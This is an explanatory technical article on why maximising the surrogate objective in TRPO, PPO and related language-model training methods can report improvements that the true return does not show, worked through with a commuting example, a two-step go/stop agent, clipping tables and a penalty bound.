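# Why maximising a policy-gradient surrogate objective can report an improvement that the true return does not show

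## Policies, returns and the objective that is maximised in their place

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Policy-gradient methods are a large family of reinforcement learning methods in which a neural network outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that turned out well more likely. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are two well-known examples, and methods closely related to PPO now train large language models.

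Each method gathers a batch of experience and then maximises a surrogate objective computed from that batch, rather than directly maximising the reward that the program will go on to collect. For small changes to the program, the surrogate and the reward rise together. A large enough change can raise the surrogate while the reward stays the same or falls, so that training appears to be improving the program when it is not.

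### States, actions and what an action is worth

A driver wants to get home quickly from work. The state is everything that affects the rest of her trip, namely the junction she has reached, the time of day and the traffic. An action is a turn. The reward for each stretch of road is minus the number of minutes it took. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, at the church she might take the main road with probability 0.8 and the side street with probability 0.2.

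The return of one evening is the sum of its rewards, so a 40-minute drive has a return of −40. Some tasks have no natural end, and for those a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. The true return of a policy π is the expected total when the policy itself is run:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R_t\Big]$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step t.

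The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. Suppose the trip from the church takes 30 minutes on average by the main road and 20 by the side street. The driver currently takes the main road 80% of the time, so the value of being at the church is −(0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20) = −28. The advantage of an action, A, is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state: +8 minutes for the side street and −2 for the main road. Because advantages are measured from this average, they sum to zero in every state when weighted by the policy's probabilities (here, 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0). The +8 applies if the driver takes the side street once and then returns to her old habits for the rest of the trip, an assumption that becomes important later.

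### One round of training

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) sets out the PPO loop in a few lines of pseudocode. The loop begins by running the current policy, which then becomes the old policy, and storing the states, actions and rewards. It also needs the probability that the old policy gave to each action. Batches can be small, and *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used 2,048 time steps per round in its simulated-robot experiments.

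Next comes an advantage estimate for every stored action. Nobody hands the algorithm the true averages of 30 and 20 minutes, so it has to guess them, usually with the help of a second network (the critic) that predicts the value of a state. The crudest estimate subtracts the critic's prediction from the return that followed. A common refinement, generalized advantage estimation, starts from the surprise at each step,

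$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where V is the critic's prediction, and adds up the present and later surprises with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step. Lee (2026), in his lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes the choice of λ as a trade: low values lean on the critic and inherit its errors, while high values lean on the sampled rewards and inherit their noise.

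With the advantages fixed, the optimiser takes many gradient steps on the same batch. Ilyas and colleagues made ten passes over each batch. Language-model training tends to use fewer steps, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives one to four per batch as common practice. At the first step, the policy being updated is identical to the old policy. From the second step on, it differs slightly from the policy that produced the data.

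Then the new policy replaces the old one, the algorithm discards the batch, and the loop starts again. The algorithm accepts the new policy without first running it to see whether its return went up. TRPO does check each proposed step, but as Lee describes it, the check recomputes the surrogate and the size of the policy change on the old batch. The first evidence about the new policy's return comes from the next batch, after the update.

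### Why the optimiser needs a stand-in

Maximising J directly would require fresh runs for every candidate policy, and each gradient step produces a new candidate. The batch shows only what happened under the old policy, and the return of any other policy depends on evenings that the driver has not driven. The plain policy gradient avoids this problem by taking one step per batch and then collecting new data, which is wasteful. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues considered taking more steps on the same batch with the plain objective, but rejected the idea because it lacks a justification and, in their experience, often led to "destructively large policy updates".

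Importance sampling can reuse the batch to evaluate a different policy. It estimates an average under one distribution p from samples of another distribution q by weighting each sample by p/q. Suppose that in ten evenings the driver took the main road eight times and the side street twice, and that she is now considering a fifty-fifty policy. The probability ratio of the new policy to the old is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the side street and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the main road. With these weights, the two side-street evenings count as five, and so do the eight main-road evenings, so the old record matches the new policy's proportions without any more driving.

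Applied to advantages, this gives the unclipped surrogate objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\, r(\theta)\, A(s,a) \,\big], \qquad r(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. In practice the expectation is an average over the batch and A is the estimate from the previous step. At the church the fifty-fifty policy scores 0.2 × 2.5 × 8 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 = 3, against 0 for the old policy. The surrogate puts the gain at three minutes, and that is correct: the new average from the church is 25 minutes, down from 28.

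The agreement is exact because only one turn of the trip changed. If the driver changes her habits at several junctions, it may not be exact, because the ratio corrects for how often she makes each turn at a junction but not for how often she arrives there. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) states that its surrogate keeps the old policy's visit frequencies, "ignoring changes in state visitation density". In general, the surrogate and the true return have the same slope at the old policy, but this makes the surrogate a useful guide only for short steps.

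The surrogate does not penalise large changes to the policy. If p is the new probability of taking the side street, the surrogate at the church is 10p − 2, which rises linearly and is largest at p = 1. Maximising it therefore produces a policy that never takes the main road from the church, based on only two evenings of data.

### Clipping, case by case

TRPO deals with this by maximising L under a limit on how far the policy may move. PPO changes the objective instead:

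$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\min\big(r(\theta) A,\; \text{clip}(r(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε by 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε by 1 + ε. A usual width is ε = 0.2, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The minimum then picks the lower of the two products, sample by sample. Which one that is depends on the sign of the advantage and on where the ratio lies, as the two turns at the church show:

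| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8 (side street) | 0.5 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 | makes the turn more likely |
| +8 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | makes the turn more likely |
| +8 | 2.5 | 20 | 9.6 | 9.6 | none |
| −2 (main road) | 0.625 | −1.25 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.1 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | makes the turn less likely |
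| −2 | 1.225 | −2.45 | −2.4 | −2.45 | makes the turn less likely |

The gradient vanishes in two of the six rows. In both, the policy has already raised the probability of a good action, or lowered that of a bad one, by more than 20 per cent. When the policy has moved the wrong way, however far, the minimum keeps the unclipped product and the gradient pulls the policy back towards the old one. This asymmetry is deliberate because it makes the clipped surrogate a lower bound on the unclipped one, so clipping can reduce a sample's contribution to the objective but never increase it.

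At the church, the clipped surrogate rises from 0 at p = 0.2 to 0.64 at p = 0.36, then stays flat up to p = 1. Clipping removes the incentive to raise p above 0.36, but it does not prevent p from going higher.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared the clipped and unclipped surrogates on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With ε = 0.2, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The version without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39. Its average was negative because of one task, a running "half cheetah", on which it ended up far worse than random. These are final scores after a million steps of training. They are a good reason to restrain the surrogate, but they do not show how much improvement it predicted for any single update.

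### Two measures of how far a policy has moved

To limit how much a policy changes, we need a way to measure the change. The total variation (TV) distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The TV distance between the old habits at the church (0.8, 0.2) and the fifty-fifty policy is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcome.

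The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution to the second, averaged under the first. For the same pair, with the old policy first, it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19. With the fifty-fifty policy first, it is about 0.22. TRPO limits the KL divergence with the old policy first, averaged over the states in the batch. Ilyas and colleagues settled on limits between 0.04 and 0.13 for TRPO, depending on the task, so going to fifty-fifty at every junction in a single update would exceed all of them. The trust region, from which TRPO takes its name, is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable.

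### What counts as an illusory improvement

The claimed gain of an update is the rise in the surrogate. Its true gain is the change in J, and the only general way to find that out is to run the new policy and average the returns. An update is an illusory improvement if its claimed gain is positive while its true gain is zero or negative. If both are positive and the claim is merely too large, the gain is overstated. (L is an average per step and J a total over a run, so comparing sizes takes a conversion factor. Comparing signs does not.)

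Suppose the driver adopts the fifty-fifty policy, with its estimated gain of three minutes, and over the next three months averages 29 minutes from the church. One explanation is that the two evenings in the side street happened to be quiet, so the +8 estimated from them was wrong. The other is that the same update also made her choice of turn worse at a junction beyond the side street. The surrogate gave this mistake little weight because the old policy seldom brought her to that junction, but the new policy brings her there every other evening.

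Measuring the true gain accurately takes more samples than an ordinary training run can collect at every update. Ilyas and colleagues moved policies along the direction of an actual update, computed the surrogate at each point, and estimated the true reward there from a million state-action pairs, nearly five hundred times the size of the training batch.

A badly chosen reward is a separate problem from an illusory improvement. If the driver scores herself only on minutes and starts running red lights, her return does go up, and the fault is in what she chose to measure. In an illusory improvement, the surrogate goes up but the return does not, and this can happen even with a well-chosen reward. Language-model training can have both problems at once. When a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward, that reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and the surrogate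 stands in for the return on that proxy.

### From conservative policy iteration to language models

The surrogate goes back to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Their "policy advantage" is the same quantity as L, the average advantage of a new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, mixes a fraction α of the policy that scores best on this measure into the old one. They showed that if the policy advantage is positive, a small enough α always improves the return, whereas at α = 1, which replaces the old policy entirely, "significant degradation could occur". Mixtures are awkward to handle with neural networks, and in 2015 the TRPO paper extended the guarantee to policies in general, then for practical use replaced it with the limit on average KL divergence. In 2017,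 PPO replaced TRPO's computationally demanding constrained optimisation with clipping.

The same construction is now used to train language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced and later used for its V3 and R1 models, keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but drops the critic. Instead, the model generates several answers to one prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Lambert's book, in its September 2026 version, also covers two newer variants. GSPO computes one ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token, and CISPO clips the ratio itself, so that no token loses its gradient. Both still reweight text generated by an earlier version of the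 model.

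## Why the surrogate matches the true gain at first and then departs from it

An exact formula links the returns of any two policies, however different they are. It goes by the name of the performance difference identity, or lemma, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites Kakade and Langford as one of the first references to state it. To get the true gain of an update, run the new policy and add up the advantages of the actions it takes:

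$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The states and actions in this sum come from the new policy, while A still measures each action's advantage over the old policy. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) interpret the identity as a form of credit assignment, the problem of dividing credit for a result among the decisions that led to it.

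### Proving the identity

One evening of the driver's trip shows why it holds. Under her old habits, the drive from work takes 40 minutes on average, 28 of them after the church. The side street leads to a bridge, and the drive home from there takes another 12 minutes under her old habits. On her first evening with the new policy, traffic is light and she reaches the church in 10 minutes. She takes the side street, reaches the bridge in 8 minutes, tries a different turn there and takes another 20 minutes to get home.

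For each stretch, take the time that her old habits would have needed from its start. Then subtract the time the stretch took and the time that her old habits would need from its end:

| Stretch | Old habits, from the start | Time taken | Old habits, from the end | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work to church | 40 | 10 | 28 | +2 |
| Church to bridge | 28 | 8 | 12 | +8 |
| Bridge to home | 12 | 20 | 0 | −8 |

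The savings add up to 2 minutes, and the drive did take 38 minutes instead of 40. The totals match because the 28 and the 12 are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel, leaving only the 40 at the start and the times actually driven. This is called a telescoping sum.

The savings are the "surprises" δ from the account of advantage estimation, computed with the old policy's true values instead of a critic's guesses. Some of them are luck, like the two minutes of light traffic. The advantage of an action is its average surprise, with the luck averaged out:

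$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \,\big|\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a\big]$$

Summing this along a run of the new policy gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t + \sum_t \gamma^{t+1} V(s_{t+1}) - \sum_t \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

Every V after the first cancels. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so the average of V(s₀) is the old policy's return, and the identity follows. Schulman and colleagues give the same proof in the appendix to the TRPO paper. The proof uses no approximation and does not assume that the two policies are close.

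### Old visits in place of new ones

To compare the identity with the surrogate, group the sum by state. Let $\rho_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state s in one run of policy π, with later visits discounted. Let $\bar{A}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) A(s,a)$ be the expected advantage of the new policy in that state. Then

$$\text{true gain} = \sum_s \rho_{\pi}(s)\, \bar{A}(s), \qquad \text{claimed gain} = \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s)\, \bar{A}(s).$$

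The second formula is the surrogate, whose ratios correct the action probabilities but not the visits. (The claimed gain is here a total over a run, which is the per-step average L multiplied by the discounted number of steps.)

Subtracting one from the other leaves the error:

$$\text{true gain} - \text{claimed gain} = \sum_s \big(\rho_{\pi}(s) - \rho_{\text{old}}(s)\big)\, \bar{A}(s)$$

With exact advantages and unlimited data there is no other error. Each state contributes its state-visit shift times the new policy's expected advantage there.

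The driver's fifty-fifty policy saves 3 minutes at the church. Suppose it also includes the new turn at the bridge, which adds 8 minutes. With her old habits, she reached the bridge on one evening in five, so the claimed gain is 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 1.4 minutes. With the new habits, she reaches it every other evening, so the true gain is 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1 minute. This loss accounts for the 29-minute average in the earlier example of an illusory improvement.

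The surrogate can also understate the gain. If the new turn at the bridge had saved 4 minutes, the surrogate gain would have been 3.8 minutes and the true gain 5 minutes. The surrogate overstates a gain when the new policy more often visits states where its choices have become worse, or less often visits states where they have become better.

Using the new policy's state visits would be more accurate, but they depend on that policy in a complicated way. Schulman and colleagues give this as their reason for not optimising the exact expression directly.

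### Equal slopes and a second-order error

At the old policy itself, the claimed and true gains are both zero. Their slopes also agree, which follows from the product rule. Differentiating the true gain with respect to the network's weights θ gives two sums:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \bar{A}(s) = \sum_s \big(\nabla_\theta \rho_\pi(s)\big)\, \bar{A}(s) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\, \nabla_\theta \bar{A}(s)$$

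The first sum is the effect of changing how often the agent visits each state. It is zero at the old policy because a policy's advantages over its own behaviour average to zero in every state, so visiting different states gains nothing. This leaves the second sum, which is the slope of the claimed gain.

As the policy moves away from the old one, the visits and the expected advantages both change roughly in proportion to the length of the step. The error is the product of these two changes, so it grows roughly with the square of the length. A step one tenth as long gives about a tenth of the surrogate gain but only about a hundredth of the error. So if the surrogate's slope at the old policy is not zero, a short enough step uphill on it also raises the true return. Kakade and Langford obtain the same pattern for their mixtures. With a mixing fraction α, the true gain is α/(1 − γ) times the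 policy advantage, plus a term of order α².

Clipping does not change how the surrogate matches the true gain near the old policy. Every probability ratio equals 1 at the old policy, well inside the clipping interval, and Schulman and colleagues note in the PPO paper that the clipped and unclipped surrogates agree to first order there.

The surrogate and the true gain have the same slope at the current policy, but, as the TRPO paper points out, this does not determine how large a step can be. Zhou, Li and Wang (2019), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, prove that the two match in value and slope there for tasks of fixed length. They train policies on simulated experience from several learned models of the environment, which give different estimates of how good each action is. Because of the match, they use the probability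 that the surrogate is positive to approximate the probability that the new policy is better than the old one. This is reasonable for small updates, and they clip the surrogate to keep updates small. For a large update, the surrogate can be positive with probability 1 while the return falls.

Suppose the driver used her new policy at only one step of the trip and her old policy at every other step. Her visits up to that step would be the old ones, so by the identity her true gain would exactly equal that step's contribution to the claimed gain. The claimed gain is therefore the sum of the gains from making each step's change alone. It omits the joint effect of making two or more changes in the same trip, such as taking the side street and then the bad turn at the bridge, and the square comes from this omission.

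The appendix to the TRPO paper makes this precise by running the two policies with the same random numbers, so that they pick the same action most of the time. If they disagree with probability at most α at each step, the surrogate's error comes from runs with at least two disagreements, and the chance of two disagreements is of order α². A second proof in the same appendix writes the remainder out in full:

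$$\text{true gain} - \text{claimed gain} = \gamma^2\, R\, N_{\text{old}}\, \Delta\, N_{\text{old}}\, \Delta\, N_{\text{new}}\, \mu_0$$

In this formula, μ₀ is the distribution of starting states and R is the reward in each state. N adds up the discounted visits that follow under the old or the new policy. Δ is the change in the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and it appears once for each of the two disagreements. Read from right to left, the formula describes a run that follows the new policy for a while, takes a changed step, follows the old policy, takes another changed step and then stays with the old policy. The formula is exact because $N_{\text{new}}$ already covers any further changes.

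### Go, then stop

We can work all of this out by hand in a very small problem. An agent chooses between "go" and "stop" at most twice. If it stops at the first point, the run ends with a reward of 0. If it goes, it reaches a second point, where stopping gives a reward of 1 and going gives 0.

The policy has one parameter, p, which is the probability of going at each point, as if the agent could not tell the two points apart. The true return is the probability of going once and then stopping, J = p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5.

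Let p₀ be the old policy's parameter. At the second point the old policy stops with probability 1 − p₀, so the value there is 1 − p₀. At the first point the value is p₀(1 − p₀). Subtracting these values from the average return after each action gives the advantages:

| Point and action | Average return after it | Advantage | Advantage at p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, go | 1 − p₀ | (1 − p₀)² | +0.81 |
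| First, stop | 0 | −p₀(1 − p₀) | −0.09 |
| Second, go | 0 | −(1 − p₀) | −0.90 |
| Second, stop | 1 | p₀ | +0.10 |

Now let the new policy go with probability p. Its expected advantage at the first point is

$$p(1-p_0)^2 - (1-p)\,p_0(1-p_0) = (1-p_0)(p-p_0),$$

and at the second point it is

$$(1-p)\,p_0 - p(1-p_0) = -(p-p_0).$$

Every run visits the first point. The old policy reaches the second point with probability p₀ and the new policy reaches it with probability p. Hence

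$$\text{claimed gain} = (1-p_0)(p-p_0) - p_0(p-p_0) = (p-p_0)(1-2p_0),$$

$$\text{true gain} = (1-p_0)(p-p_0) - p(p-p_0) = (p-p_0)(1-p_0-p).$$

The true gain is smaller than the claimed gain by exactly (p − p₀)². One factor p − p₀ is the change in visits to the second point, and the other is the size of the loss in expected advantage there. Starting from p₀ = 0.1, where the return is 0.09, the numbers are:

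| New p | Claimed gain | True gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.016 | 0.0156 | 0.0004 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.72 | −0.09 | 0.81 |

For the step to p = 0.12, the claimed and true gains barely differ. At p = 0.5, the best policy available, the claimed gain is twice the true one. Beyond that, the claimed gain keeps rising linearly while the true return falls. From p = 0.9 onwards there is no true improvement, and the surrogate is largest at p = 1, where the agent always goes twice and earns nothing.

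The advantages are correct throughout. At p = 1 the new policy gains 0.81 at the first point and loses 0.9 at the second. The surrogate multiplies that loss by 0.1, because the old policy reached the second point in one run out of ten, so it gives a gain of 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72. The new policy reaches the second point in every run, so the true gain is 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09.

### The missing ratios in a sequence of tokens

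In language-model training the reward usually arrives at the end, for the whole answer. This makes a second form of the remainder useful. By importance sampling, the true gain is the average over the old policy's answers y of

$$R(y)\,(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T - 1),$$

where R(y) is the reward, T the number of tokens and $r_t$ the probability ratio of token t. The product says how much more or less likely the whole answer has become. It too can be split into a telescoping sum:

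$$r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T - 1 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t - 1) \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} r_j$$

For two tokens this reads (r₁ − 1)r₂ + (r₂ − 1), which multiplies out to r₁r₂ − 1. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use this splitting to derive an exact formula for the true gain:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R(y)\sum_t (r_t - 1)\Big]}_{\text{claimed gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[R(y)\sum_t (r_t - 1)\Big(1 - \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} r_j\Big)\Big]}_{\text{remainder}}$$

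The surrogate replaces the product of the later tokens' ratios with 1, so it measures each token's change as if the old policy would write the rest of the answer.

The go/stop agent shows what this omission can do. Its only rewarded sequence is "go, stop", which the old policy produces with probability 0.09 when p₀ = 0.1. If p moves to 1, the ratio for "go" is 10 and the ratio for "stop" is 0. The sequence has become impossible, and the exact formula gives it a change in weight of 10 × 0 − 1 = −1. The surrogate gives it (10 − 1) + (0 − 1) = 8. Multiplied by 0.09, these are the −0.09 and the 0.72 of the table. The credit of 9 for making "go" more likely should have been multiplied by the ratio of the "stop" that had to follow, which is zero. For a general p, the remainder is

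$$p_0(1-p_0) \cdot \frac{p-p_0}{p_0} \cdot \frac{p-p_0}{1-p_0} = (p-p_0)^2,$$

as before.

In long answers, small changes per token can add up to a large discrepancy. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1 per cent more likely, relative to its old probability, the whole answer becomes 2.70 times as likely, a rise of 1.70, but the surrogate's sum rises by only 1.00. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 per cent less likely, the answer's probability falls almost to zero. Its weight, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then changes by almost −1, which is the largest fall possible, but the surrogate's sum is −10. These figures are for single answers and do not give the surrogate's overall error, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel in the average over many answers.

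The product can equally well be split from the other end, with the earlier ratios in place of the later ones:

$$r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T - 1 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{t-1} r_j\Big)(r_t - 1)$$

The product of the earlier ratios measures how much more or less often the new policy reaches this point in the text than the old policy did. A language model's state is the prompt and everything written so far, so this product is the state-visit shift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give two decompositions of the surrogate's error. One attributes the error to leaving out how the new policy reached a token, and the other to leaving out how the new policy continues from there. The total error is the same in both.

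These formulas use the raw reward and r − 1, whereas the earlier ones used the advantage and r. The two forms of the surrogate differ only by a constant. In any state the ratios average to 1 under the old policy, so subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the average of (r − 1) times the reward. Zhou and colleagues use the same rewriting. The constant does, however, change the values in training logs. Li and colleagues calculate that if training subtracts a baseline b from the reward, the surrogate starts at T(J − b) rather than zero, where J is the old policy's return. This does not affect the surrogate's slope, but it means that the surrogate's estimate of the gain is the logged value minus the value at the start of the update.

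### When maximising the surrogate cannot lower the return

In the go/stop problem, the surrogate is highest at one of the two worst policies. In another setting, the surrogate's maximum is always safe, even when it is as far as possible from the old policy.

Suppose the advantages are exact and the policy can be set independently in each state. The claimed gain is then a sum of separate terms, one for each state, and a policy maximises it by taking the action with the largest advantage in every state. The old policy's advantages average to zero in each state, so the largest one cannot be negative, and neither can the new policy's expected advantage $\bar{A}(s)$. The true gain is the sum of these expected advantages weighted by the new policy's visits. Visits are never negative, so the true gain cannot be negative, however much the visits change.

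This update is policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between working out the value of a policy and switching to the best action in every state. Schulman and colleagues observe in the TRPO paper that maximising the surrogate with no constraint gives policy iteration. They explain why it works as above, by showing that an update with a nonnegative expected advantage at every state cannot lower the return.

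Giving the go/stop agent two parameters removes the problem. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of going at the first and second points, both starting at 0.1. The claimed gain becomes 0.9(p₁ − 0.1) − 0.1(p₂ − 0.1), which reaches its maximum of 0.82 at p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. That policy always goes at the first point and stops at the second. It earns 1 every time and has a true gain of 0.91, so the surrogate understates the improvement. Going at both points still has a claimed gain of 0.72 and a true gain of −0.09, but it no longer maximises the surrogate.

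The improvement at the surrogate's maximum can therefore be illusory only if at least one of the conditions fails. In practice, training usually violates all of them to some degree.

The most obvious reason is that the states share parameters. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update that makes an action more likely in one state can also make it more likely in others where it is harmful. In the one-parameter agent, which is an extreme case, maximising the surrogate causes a loss at the second point because the gain at the first outweighs it when both are weighted by the old policy's visits. Kakade and Langford warned of this problem, and guaranteed improvement from a full replacement of the old policy only if the new policy chose a better action at every state.

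Errors in the estimated advantages can make the policy worse even when each state has its own parameters, because the action that looks best may not be. Kakade and Langford quote a standard bound on the loss from choosing the best-looking action in every state. If no state's estimated value is off by more than ε, the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 198ε, so the guarantee allows a small error in the values to cause a large loss. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that when a neural network or other function approximates the values, its errors can corrupt policy updates and cause oscillation or divergence, even with infinite data. The TRPO paper likewise says it is typically unavoidable that some states have a negative expected advantage, because of estimation and approximation errors.

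The claimed gain also gives zero weight to states that the old policy never visits, so it does not change with what the new policy does there. Suppose the two-parameter agent's old policy always stops at the first point and goes or stops with equal chance at the second. With exact advantages, a new policy that always goes at the first point has a claimed gain of 0.5, whatever it does at the second. If it also always goes at the second point, the true gain is zero. Textbook policy iteration avoids this problem because it computes the best action in every state, visited or not. This is why the TRPO paper, when it states that policy iteration improves the policy, mentions actions with a positive advantage in states that have a nonzero probability of being visited.

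A state can also disappear from the data during training. Kakade and Langford describe a problem with two states, i and j, in which the agent starts by spending 80 per cent of its time in i and 20 per cent in j. Improving the policy in i makes the agent stay there longer, and its time in j falls as low as one step in ten million. The average reward then stays flat for a long time, because further progress depends on what the agent does in j. A batch of a few thousand steps from such a policy would almost certainly contain no visits to j, so the surrogate computed from it would not measure the effect of changing the policy there.

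### The same agent with clipping

With clipping at ε = 0.2, the one-parameter agent can no longer jump from p = 0.1 to p = 1. The calculation again assumes exact advantages and a batch large enough to remove all noise. While p₀ is below 0.5, the surrogate slopes upwards, so p rises. The ratio for "go" is then p/p₀, above 1, and the ratio for "stop" is (1 − p)/(1 − p₀), below 1. Each kind of sample adds something to the slope of the surrogate until clipping removes it:

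| Sample | Advantage | Contribution to the slope | Clipping removes it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point, go | positive | (1 − p₀)² | p > 1.2p₀ |
| First point, stop | negative | p₀(1 − p₀) | p > 0.2 + 0.8p₀ |
| Second point, go | negative | −p₀(1 − p₀) | never |
| Second point, stop | positive | −p₀² | never |

The four contributions add up to 1 − 2p₀, the slope found before. Both samples from the second point keep their gradient, because raising p lowers their terms in the surrogate. Once p passes 1.2p₀, the first contribution becomes zero and the remaining three add up to −p₀². The clipped surrogate therefore peaks at p = 1.2p₀ for any p₀ below 0.5.

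| Old p | New p | Ratio for "go" | Ratio for "stop" | Claimed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.978 | +0.0160 | +0.0156 |
| 0.48 | 0.576 | 1.2 | 0.815 | +0.0038 | −0.0054 |

When the policy starts at 0.1, clipping works well, stopping it at 0.12, where almost all of the gain in the surrogate is real. When the policy starts at 0.48, it overshoots the best value, 0.5, and the return falls from 0.2496 to 0.2442. Clipping does not prevent this because every ratio stays within the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The clipped and unclipped surrogates are therefore equal, and both show an improvement.

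The surrogate fails here because the permitted step is always 20 per cent of p₀, however small the slope. At p₀ = 0.48 the slope is only 0.04, so for a step of 0.096 the surrogate shows a gain of 0.096 × 0.04 = 0.0038. The error depends only on the step and is 0.096² = 0.0092, more than twice the gain. The true return does not improve when the step is at least as large as the slope, which here means 0.2p₀ ≥ 1 − 2p₀, or p₀ of about 0.455 and above. The same happens above 0.5, with the probability of stopping in place of the probability of going.

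Suppose the update is repeated from p = 0.1 and the optimiser finds the exact maximum of the clipped surrogate each time. The surrogate gain is then positive in every round. For the first nine rounds the true return also rises each time, from 0.09 to 0.2497 in total, as p grows by 20 per cent per round to 0.516. The tenth round lowers p to 0.419, with a surrogate gain of +0.0031 but a true gain of −0.0063. The eleventh raises the true return again by bringing p back to 0.503, and the twelfth lowers it. From then on, every second update lowers the true return, unless p lands exactly on 0.5, where the slope is zero.

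The harm is slight in this example, because the return never falls below 0.24 once p has come close to 0.5. A real PPO run takes a limited number of gradient steps and need not reach the exact maximum, so it may overshoot by more or less than this.

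## How far a step can go before the guarantee fails

The surrogate's error grows roughly with the square of the step, so a short enough step up the surrogate also raises the true return. Working out how short requires an upper limit on the error that holds for every task and every pair of policies. Subtracting this limit (the penalty) from the claimed gain leaves a lower bound on the true gain:

$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{claimed gain} - \text{penalty}$$

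If the right-hand side of the bound is positive, the update is guaranteed to improve the true return. If it is negative, the update may still improve the return, but the bound does not guarantee it.

### Deriving the penalty

The error comes from the shift in how often each state is visited, multiplied by the new policy's expected advantage $\bar{A}(s)$ in that state. Schulman and colleagues bound each factor separately. Let α be the largest TV distance between the old and new policies in any state, and let $A_{\max}$ be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

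Sampling both policies with shared random numbers can make them choose the same action with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ in every state. The new policy gains nothing over the old one when the actions match, and the advantages of the two actions differ by at most $2A_{\max}$ when they don't. So the expected advantage $\bar{A}(s)$ is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}$ in absolute value.

Now run both policies side by side. At step t they are in the same state unless they have already disagreed at one of the t earlier steps, and the probability of that is at most tα. Runs that have not separated contribute no error. In those that have, the expected advantages in the two states differ by at most $4\alpha A_{\max}$. The error at step t is therefore at most $4A_{\max}\alpha^2 t$. Discounting and adding up over all steps turns t into γ/(1 − γ)², which gives the bound:

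$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{claimed gain} - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

One factor of α comes from the expected advantages and the other from the state visits. The penalty is proportional to $A_{\max}$, so doubling every reward doubles both sides of the bound. The factor of 4 allows for the worst combination of signs.

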